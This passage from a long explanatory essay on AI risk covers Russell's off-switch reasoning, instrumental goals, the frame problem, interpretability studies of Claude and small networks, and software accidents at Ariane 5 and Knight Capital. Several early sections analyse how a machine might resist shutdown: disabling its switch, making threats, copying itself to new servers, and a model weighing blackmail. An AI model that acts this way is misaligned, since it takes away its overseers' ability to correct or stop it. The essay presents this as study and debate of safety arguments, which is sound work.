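If the machine chooses whichever action makes finishing more likely, it disables the switch. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The machine has no term for survival in its objective and gains nothing by running after the job is done. If shutting down at midnight were somehow the only way to guarantee that the archive got translated, the same calculation would lead the machine to shut itself down.

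The result holds only if the machine has a model of the world that includes the switch and the effect of pressing it, can disable the switch, and has an objective that counts only the translation. AlphaGo lacks such a model, so it does nothing to protect its power supply. Designers could make the machine leave the switch alone by adding a penalty for disabling it of more than 0.198, the difference between the two figures. But they would have to define in advance everything that counts as interfering with the switch, and *The shutdown problem* lists other ways to avoid a shutdown, such as making promises or threats, copying oneself to new servers, and blocking people's access to the power source.

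The attempt also has to be likely to work. If failure were certain to get the machine switched off, an attempt would be worth making only if its chance of success were above 80%, since 0.8 × 0.99 is 0.792. A machine with this objective would therefore leave the switch alone until it was skilful enough to exceed that threshold. This makes it risky to infer from a weak system's good behaviour that a stronger one will behave well too.

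### A machine that is unsure what people want

The calculation also assumes that the chance of 0.2 is the same whether or not translating the archive is a good idea, which treats the person at the switch as a random hazard, like lightning. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Russell and three colleagues (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), drops this assumption. It considers a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but isn't certain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which gives the person a chance to press the switch.

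Suppose the archive might contain private letters that nobody should circulate. Finishing the translation is worth +1 if the person would want it and −1 if it would do harm, and not finishing is worth 0. The machine assigns a probability of 0.8 to the person wanting the translation. The person knows what is in the archive, and will press the switch if the translation would do harm but not otherwise. The chance of a shutdown is therefore still 0.2, and leaving the switch alone is still worth 0.792. But disabling it is now worth only 0.99 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 0.594, because the machine would sometimes finish a harmful translation.

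| | Objective is to finish the translation | Objective is to do what the person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch working | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| Disable the switch | 0.990 | 0.594 |

The machine can now learn about its own objective from whether the person presses the switch. If the person leaves it running, it can infer that the translation is a good idea, and if the person stops it, that stopping is better. Even when the machine is very confident, with a 0.99 chance that the person wants the translation, leaving the switch alone is worth slightly more than disabling it, about 0.980 against 0.970. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that such a robot never gains by disabling the switch if the person always decides correctly.

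People sometimes decide wrongly. Suppose the person errs equally often whether the machine is right or wrong. The machine that is 80% sure still does better by leaving the switch alone, as long as the person errs less than 20% of the time. The machine that is 99% sure will override anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. Sometimes we'd want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible. But a machine that is overconfident about what people want, or that underestimates their judgement, will override capable adults too. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the person communicates a preference to the robot. If the person is not perfectly rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

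Designers can't solve this by making the machine as unsure as possible, because a machine with no idea what people want is not much use to them. Another difficulty is that in the original model, the machine can learn what the person at the switch wants only from that person. A machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

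Russell's proposal shows that a goal-directed machine need not resist its makers. That counts against Omohundro's claim only if designers build machines as Russell proposes, since the claim was about machines without special precautions. The proposal also assumes that designers can give a machine the objective of serving a person's real preferences, whatever they turn out to be. Someone who accepts the third premise of the danger argument, that machines will sometimes have objectives we did not want, may doubt that designers can do this.

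### What the argument does need

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) attributes its dangerous scenarios to AI systems trying to achieve their goals, not to any "explicit malicious intent towards humans". The researchers describe agency as a combination of goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances, meaning the range of things a system can do. A completely paralysed person, for example, may be very intelligent and want a great deal, but has no way to act on the world. They hold that people could lose control of a system that had all three properties to a high degree.

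This suggests ways to make AI safer that don't depend on whether it has a will. Developers can restrict a system's knowledge to one field, limit its actions, or allow it to plan only a short way ahead. Bengio and colleagues prefer to remove goal-directedness. They propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and estimate the probability of answers to questions, but would not act to bring anything about. Developers could use it to check actions that other AI systems propose.

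These safeguards are less secure than they sound, for two reasons. First, limiting a system to the internet doesn't limit it very much. Bengio and colleagues observe that the leader of an organization could now do the whole job remotely, and human hackers already cause plenty of damage that way. Second, someone can make the system goal-directed again. Bengio mentions Auto-GPT, a fairly simple program that turned ChatGPT into a system that pursued goals. It took a goal, repeatedly prompted ChatGPT for the next step, and acted on the answers.

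To refute this version of the argument, critics should therefore try to show that AI systems will not pursue goals in any stable way, that they won't be clever enough to outmanoeuvre people, or that people will keep control of what the systems can do. Proving that the systems lack free will would not rule out any of the argument's three conditions.

### Dangers without a goal-directed system

Some arguments about AI danger don't require AI to have goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides the risks by cause. The first category is misuse, in which people deliberately do harm with a system that may work exactly as its designers intended. The second is misalignment, in which systems pursue goals that conflict with what people wanted, as in the argument above. The third is systemic risk, which arises from how AI fits into economies and governments and does not "require any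 single AI system to behave badly".

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues developed one such argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies depend on people for work, taxes, purchases and military service, which gives people some influence over them. If AI systems come to do most of the work, institutions will have less need to keep ordinary people content and may gradually stop serving them. This could happen without anyone losing control of a particular machine, through steps that are each sensible for whoever takes them. For example, a company might replace its analysts because its competitors have done so, and a ministry might automate its casework to clear a backlog.

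This argument fits surprisingly well with the view that AI systems are only tools. Rehak complains that talk of AI taking jobs hides the managers who decided to cut them, and gradual disempowerment consists largely of such decisions. The argument depends on other disputable claims, in particular that voters and owners would fail to use their remaining influence before they lost it, but someone who rejects the idea of machine goals still has to answer it.

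### How general are instrumental goals?

Generalizing from one goal-directed machine and its switch to powerful AI systems requires further argument. Bostrom thinks that staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, and gaining better technology and more resources would help with almost any final goal. If he is right, a powerful machine will, almost whatever its final goal, want these things as a means to it. Bengio makes the same claim about survival, power and knowledge in his FAQ. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are more reserved in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, where they call the early arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical".

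The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the claim with the mathematics of rational choice in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He supposed that a superintelligent machine's desires had been picked at random, and asked whether rationality alone would make some choices more likely than others. He found that the machine would be more likely to make choices that left less to chance, preserved its existing desires, and gave it more choices later on. He found no tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. He concluded that his results gave at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

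The archive example shows why random desires make a difference. Its result depends on the machine having an objective it can't achieve while it is off. A machine that only wanted it to rain in Lisbon tomorrow would have no reason to care about its switch, since it couldn't affect the rain whether it was on or off. If we chose goals at random, many of them might be like that.

Developers choose goals deliberately, though. They want machines that get things done, and a machine usually has to keep running to do that, so the goals people actually give AI systems may be more dangerous in this respect than random ones. But developers can also choose goals with limits, such as finishing by Friday within a budget and stopping when asked. Gallow's result is a good reply to the claim that nearly every possible goal leads to a struggle for survival, but a weaker reply to worries about the particular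 goals that companies find useful.

A second gap is that the calculation gives the translating machine a reason to stay on until morning, but not a reason to take over a country. The machine might do just as well by working faster, or by persuading the operator that the job is worth finishing. We can conclude that it would disempower humanity only if we also assume that its task is very large or has no end, that people stand in its way, and that it is capable enough to overcome them at an acceptable risk. Carlsmith treats these as separate steps with separate probabilities, which seems right.

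### The frame problem

Heylighen objects more radically that no machine could do the planning the argument requires. In classic AI research, the frame problem is the difficulty of working out which of the countless facts and possible events in an open-ended world are relevant to what one is doing. Heylighen illustrates it with chess, where a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns. This gives about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences to consider, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world has far more possibilities than a chessboard.

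Heylighen then asks how a machine that maximizes paperclips could remove every obstacle in its way. It would have to list them all, including hurricanes, rust, termites, blackouts, nesting birds and sunspots, and find the best strategy against each. The strategies would also interfere with one another. If the machine replaced wooden parts with metal ones because of termites, it would have more rust. Heylighen concludes that goals as broad as power or the removal of obstacles would increase the number of possibilities even further, and that faster computers could never keep up with that growth.

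This would be decisive if a machine had to find the *best* plan to be dangerous, but it doesn't. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by examining only a minute fraction of the possible sequences of moves. Heylighen would answer that chess programs rely on rules of thumb made for chess, which don't carry over to other problems. That is a fair point about Deep Blue. Still, the translating machine only has to notice one switch, and it can do that without listing every possible obstacle, just as people lock their front doors without first listing every way a burglar might get in.

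Heylighen also accepts that language models have got around the frame problem. They learn from enormous amounts of text which next steps are plausible in a given context, so they never have to search through all the others. His argument is therefore a dilemma: a machine that rigidly maximized one quantity would have too many possibilities to search through, while one that had learned what is relevant would have learned it from people and absorbed their values along with their knowledge. If asked to design a paperclip factory, the second machine would never propose using human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step.

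The first half of the dilemma can now be partly measured. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task that a system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reached about three and a half minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure beyond that point. To complete a task that takes a skilled person two working days, a system has to get through many steps, repeatedly working out what matters and recovering when something goes wrong.

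These figures are inconclusive. METR's tasks are mostly in software, where a system can often test whether its work has succeeded, and a 50% success rate would be too low to rely on in a coup. Heylighen cites early results from 2026 in which AI agents did significantly worse than humans on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power. Nobody has measured how well AI systems carry out plans that take years and meet human opposition. But if the frame problem made long chains of useful steps impossible for machines, the length of the tasks they can complete should have stopped growing well before it reached days. The evidence therefore suggests that open-endedness makes planning harder for these systems but doesn't prevent it.

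The other half of the dilemma, that a machine flexible enough to be dangerous will have objectives much like ours, concerns the third premise. It is partly right, since a language model does seem far less likely than Bostrom's imaginary maximizer to treat people as raw material. But human writing also describes people who lie to keep their jobs and fight to stay alive, and a model that has learned what people plausibly do next has learned about them too. Bengio and colleagues worry that a very capable system with only "ordinary human self-preservation instincts" or ordinary moral flaws could be a serious danger. Heylighen's own example, in which a model considers blackmail to save its user's job, shows that a plausible next step can be unethical.

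Heylighen has another, possibly better objection that doesn't rely on the frame problem. He argues that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in dealing with systems like markets, societies and the weather, because nobody has the information needed to predict them well. If so, even a very intelligent machine might have no great advantage over experienced people, which would cast doubt on the first premise. The strength of this objection depends on what the machine has to predict. A plan to run the world economy would need forecasts that perhaps no one can make, but a plan to copy files to another server before the operator returns would not.

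## Whether a trained system's behaviour was programmed

The argument about AI danger assumes that some machines will have objectives nobody wanted. That would be easier to rule out if people had written every rule a machine follows, because they could read the rules and find the bad one. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory, for example, could have looked for the instruction that set production to the maximum. Whether anyone could do the same with a chatbot depends on which parts of a trained system engineers write.

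### One weight

Engineers who train a neural network write or choose four main things. The *architecture* determines which numbers the network multiplies and adds, and in what order, but not the values of the weights. The *score* measures how good an output is. Engineers usually use a score where lower is better, called the loss. The *update rule* determines how each weight changes to improve the score, and the *data* are the examples the network trains on. Training then sets the values of the weights.

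A network with a single weight shows how this works. Its architecture is y = wx, so it multiplies its input x by the weight w. The data contains one example, in which x is 2 and y should be 6. The loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)², and the weight starts at 0.

With the weight at 0, the network outputs 0, which is 6 too low. A larger weight would reduce the loss. The slope of the loss, which is 2 × error × x, shows how steeply, and here it is −24. The update rule subtracts the slope times a step size of 0.1, so the weight rises from 0 to 2.4. Then the same thing happens again:

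| Step | Weight | Output for x = 2 | Error | Slope | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −6 | −24 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 4.8 | −1.2 | −4.8 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 2.88 | 5.76 | −0.24 | −0.96 | 2.976 |

Each step closes four-fifths of the remaining gap, so the weight approaches 3, and the network ends up tripling its input. The whole training program is this:

```
w = 0
repeat 20 times:
    error = w * x - y
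    slope = 2 * error * x
    w = w - 0.1 * slope
```

Nothing in the code specifies tripling. If the example has y = 10 instead of y = 6, the same code takes the weight to 4, then 4.8, then 4.96, approaching 5. Since the code is identical in both cases, one network triples and the other multiplies by five because of the data.

Through the code, the engineer still decides whether the network learns at all and what kinds of rule it can learn. With a step size of 0.25, the weight would alternate between 0 and 6 forever, and the network would learn nothing. The network also could not learn to add 1 to its input from any data, because its architecture only lets it multiply.

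It is fair to say that whoever chose the example also chose the 3, since anyone can divide 6 by 2. Suppose we add a second example, in which x is 1 and y should be 5. The first example pulls the weight towards 3 and the second towards 5, and it settles at 3.4, which fits neither exactly. Nobody typed 3.4, though a person could work it out by hand in advance. With billions of weights and trillions of examples, the only practical way to learn what the weights will be is to run the training.

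### Two hundred lines

Language models follow the same plan. Their examples are pieces of text, and the loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the word that came next. In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, published a program that trains and runs a very small model of this type in 200 lines of Python. The file contains everything the method needs, including the architecture, the code that calculates the slope for each weight, and the update rule. Karpathy writes in *microgpt* that everything else only makes the method more efficient.

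Karpathy's program reads a list of names and learns to invent new ones. Kartones's *Learning LLMs Through MicroGPT* reproduces a run in which the model learned from 32,033 names and had 4,192 weights. Of those weights, 432 come from describing each of the model's 27 symbols with 16 numbers. The code fixes how many weights there are and where they go, but it doesn't specify which letters tend to follow which. The trained model has to capture some of those patterns to produce anything like a name.

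Commercial models have hundreds of billions of weights and learn from trillions of words or pieces of words, according to Aktagon's *MicroGPT* (2026). The largest version of Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta lets people download, has 405 billion weights, nearly 100 million times as many as Karpathy's model. The code behind such a model is much longer than Karpathy's 200 lines, partly because it has to divide the work among thousands of chips and developers add further rounds of training to turn a text predictor into a chatbot. But it is not 100 million times as long, which would be about 20 billion lines.

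This is what Yudkowsky and Soares mean when they say that developers grow AI systems. In *Grown, Not Crafted*, part of the online supplement to their book, they accept that AI systems are code running on computers but deny that these systems resemble traditional handcrafted software. The word "grown" understates how much engineers do, but it is accurate about the weights, which no engineer sets by hand.

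### Turing's two replies to Lovelace

Turing discussed both the method and the argument about it in 1950, in the paper best known for the Turing test. He gave two replies to Lovelace there, and the more famous reply is the weaker one.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied to a variant of Lovelace's remark, the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he worked out what to expect of them in a hurry and got it wrong. He blamed the opposite view on a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

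He was right about the fallacy, but a behaviour that surprises people may still have been programmed. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to work out from its replies how it would answer a number they had not tried. Turing had written every instruction that produced those replies, even though they would have surprised anybody.

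Turing's other reply comes later in the paper, where he asked how to write a program that could pass his test. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that at that rate the job might take sixty people fifty years. He proposed instead to write a much simpler program, like the mind of a child, and educate it. He had already taught one such machine a few things using rewards and punishments, but he thought his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

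Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent, whereas in ordinary computing the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. He thought that once machines could learn, it was strange to say they can do only what we know how to order them to do. *Turing's Responses to Two Objections* (Abramson, 2008) argues that learning machines are the key to understanding his answer to Lovelace. That seems right, because this reply, unlike the one about surprise, is about where the machine's rules come from.

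Turing also asked how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. He answered that some rules stay fixed, while the ones that change are "of a rather less pretentious kind". In the one-weight program, the loop stays the same and the weight changes. Turing suggested a parallel with the United States Constitution, which lays down how Congress makes laws. Congress follows it when it passes a tax bill, but the people who wrote the Constitution did not write the bill.

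### What Samuel wrote and what his program learned

Samuel built one of the first programs to raise the question. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that the program could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to beat its author's standard of checkers. He later insisted that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in.

The program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it might reach. Each score was a sum of terms measuring such things as control of the centre, and each term had a coefficient that set how much it counted. Samuel wrote a list of 38 terms, but the program chose which 16 to use at any time and set their coefficients itself.

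It did this by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. After each move, Alpha compared its earlier score for the position with a new one it got by looking further ahead. If the new score was higher, Alpha gave more weight to the terms that had counted in favour of the position and less to those that had counted against it. It also dropped terms that proved useless and tried others from the list. Beta kept its scoring fixed during a game and adopted Alpha's when Alpha won. If Alpha lost too often, the program made a drastic change to its scoring in case its earlier adjustments had been going in the wrong direction.

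The scoring changed a lot in the first 28 games. At least 20 terms had the largest coefficient at some point, and two returned to the top with their signs reversed, so what had counted in a player's favour now counted against the player, or vice versa. Partway through the series, opponents found the program "tricky but beatable". By the end it was approaching better-than-average play, although it had not learned to win a certain ending with two kings against one. Even the much improved version in Samuel's 1967 follow-up could not beat the masters.

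Samuel could fairly claim to have written part of this behaviour, because the learning procedure could not change one further term, which compared the number of pieces on each side. If the term's sign were reversed, Samuel noted, the program would play to lose its pieces and would get better at losing them with practice. He described the term as in effect one of the instructions that defined the machine's task. Without it, the program might have settled on a score unrelated to good play, such as the number of squares on the board. That number never changes, so Alpha's earlier and later scores would always have matched.

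So Samuel wrote the aim and the list of things the program could consider, but not the coefficients that set how much each of them mattered. He couldn't have written those because he didn't know the right values, and he had also failed to define some of the concepts that expert players seemed to use. His later principle fits the aim well, but it fits the coefficients only if "put in" includes everything a program works out from its own games.

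Samuel at least knew what each coefficient multiplied, because he had written the terms. Nobody writes such terms for a modern neural network. Its weights are unlabelled numbers, and researchers have to study the network after training to find out what rules it follows.

### Clock arithmetic

The best-understood case is a small network that learned modular addition, which is addition on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on this task and then worked out in full how the networks got their answers.

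These networks add by rotation. On a 12-hour clock each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full circle and 60 degrees more, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. The network has no dial, but it can represent an angle by its sine and cosine, and combine two angles with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

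It then scores every possible answer, and the answer whose angle matches the total scores highest. With a single speed of rotation, neighbouring answers would get almost the same score. The networks therefore use several speeds at once, between three and eight according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), and only the right answer scores highly at all of them. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by examining the weights and removing parts of the mechanism to see how the answers changed.

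The researchers could also follow how the method arose. These networks first memorize the sums in their training data and fail on others, then much later start solving the others too, seemingly suddenly, a phenomenon called grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the underlying change was gradual. The rotation mechanism grew stronger while the network was still relying on memorized answers, and training then removed those answers.

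The engineers who wrote the training code did not program the network to add using trigonometry. Their choice of training settings does influence the method, since changing those settings can produce a network that does the same sums by a different mechanism. But choosing a setting that happens to lead to a method is not the same as writing the method.

Multiplication took longer to understand. Researchers thought that networks used a messier procedure for it, until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced the apparent mess to the mathematical tool used to analyse them. Analysis with a better tool showed that the networks convert multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. On a clock with 7 hours, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. The second power is 2 and the fourth is 4, so to multiply 2 by 4, one adds the exponents 2 and 4 and looks up the sixth power, which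 is 1. The ordinary product is 8, which is also 1 on that clock.

Researchers could explain these networks completely because they are tiny and have only one job. They show that a network can come to follow a precise rule that no one wrote, and that experts may need years to find out what the rule is.

### Sums and rhymes in a chatbot

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied similar methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chatbot model the company was selling at the time. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable ideas, and traced how these features affected one another. They then tested their conclusions by strengthening or suppressing particular features and observing how the output changed.

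When the model adds 36 and 59, some features estimate the answer as somewhere near 92. Others deal only with the last digits, including one that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes an answer ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this is because the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

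The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that does not look like a sum. It was active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose year of publication is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998. An engineer is unlikely to have written a rule for adding last digits and connected it to the dates of academic journals.

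Researchers disagree about how language models do arithmetic. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three other models place numbers on a curve like a coiled spring and add them by a version of the clock method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) finds a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each respond to some pattern in the numbers. Different models may well use different methods. Unlike a calculator's programmers, the models' programmers specified no method that researchers could look up to settle the question.

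Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude writes rhymes. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had begun the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise until the end of the line and only then look for a rhyme, because such models produce one word at a time. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that led up to "habit". In 25 other poems, they added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the new line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases.

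There are several reasons for caution. The team found planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. Its methods satisfactorily explained about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the published cases are the ones where they succeeded. The team also traced the connections in a simplified replacement for the model that leaves out a good deal, although it ran the experiments that changed the poems on the real model.

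Tests on other models have had mixed results. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that information about the coming rhyme is present at the line break in larger open models but not in smaller ones. That alone doesn't show that a model uses the information, so *What's the plan?* (2026) tests for planning by changing a model's internal state early in a line and measuring the effect on the rhyme and the words that lead up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that planning in the Qwen-3 family of models improves with size, but that these models make little use of it in couplets. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found no plan at the line break in models 100 to 1,000 times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its search method differed from Anthropic's, so it could have missed a plan that took another form.

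The general claim that language models plan their rhymes is therefore unproven, though the finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku is better supported. That finding matters for the question of authorship because Anthropic's researchers had access to all the code and every weight, and still guessed wrong about how their own company's model wrote a couplet. A programmer who forgets what a piece of code does can reread it, but the researchers could not learn the model's method just by reading its weights.

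### The weights as part of the program

Someone who thinks AI only follows its programming can accept all these findings. On this view, a program is whatever determines what the machine does, so the weights are part of it. Once the one-weight network has settled on 3, the engineer could delete the training loop and keep a single line, y = 3x. Someone reading that line couldn't tell whether a person had typed the 3 or training had produced it.

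This is correct, and it means that a trained system is programmed in the executed sense as fully as any calculator. But the same example shows that being programmed in this sense doesn't establish that a person wrote the rule. If an engineer who wanted a tripling machine typed the 3 in one file, and training produced the 3 in an identical file, the computer would execute both the same way, even though a person wrote the rule only in the first. Finding out whether a rule has an author therefore requires looking at how it got there.

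A defender might answer that the training code, data and starting weights together determine the result, so the people who chose them wrote it indirectly. This answer runs into the fallacy Turing described, the assumption that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences. John Conway wrote the rule of the Game of Life, which fixes everything a glider does, but nobody designed the glider. One of his colleagues noticed it while tracking how another pattern developed. If setting the conditions that determine a behaviour counted as writing it, authorship would no longer imply that anyone had the resulting behaviour in mind, and authorship was reassuring because it implied this.

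The defender has a better argument, which is that developers deliberately shape a chatbot's behaviour. They select and filter the text it learns from, and they pay people to write example answers and to judge which of two answers is better. They also write documents describing how they want it to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model uses a written principle to compare pairs of answers, and its judgements help determine the score used in further training. People wrote those principles in plain language, so it seems odd to say that no one wrote the resulting behaviour.

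This argument works well for much of what chatbots do. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a bomb because its developers wrote a principle against it and trained the model to follow that principle, they are responsible for the refusal, much as Samuel was responsible for his program trying to keep its pieces. Talk of "growing" AI can obscure this responsibility. A developer who chose to train a model to flatter its users would still be responsible for the flattery, even if the model was "grown".

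But while a computer carries out a line of code directly, a principle affects the weights only through examples and scores, and many different rules can fit the same ones. Turing noted that a pupil taught only by reward and punishment can't receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. When a rater prefers one answer to another, the network receives the preference but not the reason for it. Training may produce the rule the developers intended or one that merely agrees with it on the training cases, and they have to test the model to find out which.

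In one of Anthropic's own cases, Claude was slow to refuse a request because it finished its sentence first, which nobody had decided it should do. A user asked it to put together the first letters of some words, which spelled "bomb", and to explain how to make one. Developers had trained the model to refuse such requests, but it began to answer. Part of the reason, the researchers found, was that once it had started a sentence, features that favour grammatical and consistent text pushed it to carry on. It refused only when it reached the start of the next sentence.

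Developers author some of a trained system's behaviours more fully than others. A developer may write down an aim that the model learns faithfully, as seems to happen with much of chatbots' politeness. A developer may want a result, such as correct sums, without knowing how the network achieves it. The model may also develop a habit that no one asked for.

### Dretske on learning and meaning

Even if nobody wrote the rule, Searle could still object that a machine's internal states mean something only to its users, so their meaning can't explain what the machine does. Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that learning could change this.

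He starts from the fact that something can have both a meaning and effects without the meaning contributing to the effects. If a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the pitch and loudness explain it, and the words she was singing are irrelevant. The question is whether the meaning of an internal state ever affects what the state does.

In a thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a circuit that switches on the furnace. The bend indicates the temperature, and that helps explain why the furnace comes on, but only because an engineer connected the strip to the furnace to make use of what the bend indicates.

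A bird that eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, gets sick and afterwards avoids butterflies with those markings. Seeing the markings produces a brain state that did not stop the bird from pecking before but now does. Learning, not an engineer, gave this role to that state, and did so because the state indicates that this kind of butterfly is present. Dretske concludes that the bird behaves as it does because of what its internal state means, and that this time the explanation involves only the bird and its experience.

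Trained networks look more like the bird than the thermostat in this respect. The feature in Claude that responds to a 6 and a 9 promotes answers ending in 5 because a 5 tended to follow in the training text where that feature was active, and training strengthened connections that improved the model's predictions. The connection exists because of what the feature indicates, and nobody at Anthropic made it on purpose. If Dretske is right, meaning in a trained system doesn't have to come from its programmer, even though it does in a thermostat.

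A common objection to Dretske's account is that it gives too much weight to a system's history. Suppose a programmer typing numbers at random happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained network. The two systems would be identical and behave identically, but on Dretske's account only the trained one would behave as it does because of what its states mean. Many philosophers think that what something does now should be explained by its current state.

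Dretske can reply that what set off a piece of behaviour is a separate question from why the system is built so that this cause has this effect. The first question has the same answer for both systems, but the second is about the past. In the same way, it isn't strange to explain two identical scars differently if one came from an operation and the other from a fall. The reply also covers the copies that companies run on thousands of computers, most of which took no part in the training, since the connections in each copy are there because the original learned them. The only case left is the network typed by chance, and with billions of weights nobody is going to come across one.

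## Whether following a program rules out unintended harm

Older software has caused expensive accidents that nobody intended, even though people wrote every line and the machine carried it out. It should be safer to infer that programmed behavior was intended with this software than with a trained network, which can follow a rule that nobody wrote. In two of the accidents, investigators worked out in detail what the machines did and why.

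### A rocket that met its specification

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the accident to a number too big for the space a computer had reserved for it (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

The rocket had two identical units for measuring its orientation and movement, one active and one in reserve. Both ran software that engineers had reused from the earlier Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which can't hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed safely below the limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit about 37 seconds after the ignition sequence began.

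The specification required a unit to report any error of this kind, save a record of it, and shut down its processor. The reserve unit did so first, and the active one followed about a twentieth of a second later. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The figures seemed to show that the rocket had swung off course, so the main computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. This turned the rocket so sharply that the air tore its boosters loose, and the self-destruct system went off as designed.

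No component had burnt out, so Samuel's exception for malfunctions doesn't apply. The Board described the two units as "still healthy" when they switched off, and wrote that their supplier "was only following the specification given to it". The software was deterministic, so it failed in the same way when investigators later ran it on the ground with data from the actual flight, but its determinism hadn't prevented the failure.

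The engineers had reasons for each of their choices, but nobody intended the combined result. They had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they thought the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The calculation that failed was of no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because on earlier Ariane rockets this allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown, which had been useful once, in 1989. They had the computer shut down after an error because they expected errors to come from random hardware faults, which a backup unit can handle.

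### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its order router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. The router's servers still held the code for a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg counted the shares it traded so that it would stop once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the software and didn't check whether Power Peg would still work.

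According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight wrote new code in 2012 to replace an old trading function called Power Peg, and reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed one. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the signal reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Because its count of filled shares didn't work, Power Peg kept sending child orders after the parent orders were full.

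In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff were watching for much of this time, but couldn't tell where the trades were coming from. In one attempt to stop the trades, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and Power Peg started on those servers too. The computers had carried out an instruction meant to limit the damage, and it made the damage worse. Wiener had warned that a machine might finish its work before its owners understood what it was doing, and the SEC said that speed can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

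### Ten instructions

Both accidents involved large systems that many people had worked on for years. One might think that the author of a very small program would at least know what it was going to do. The following program has only ten instructions:

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
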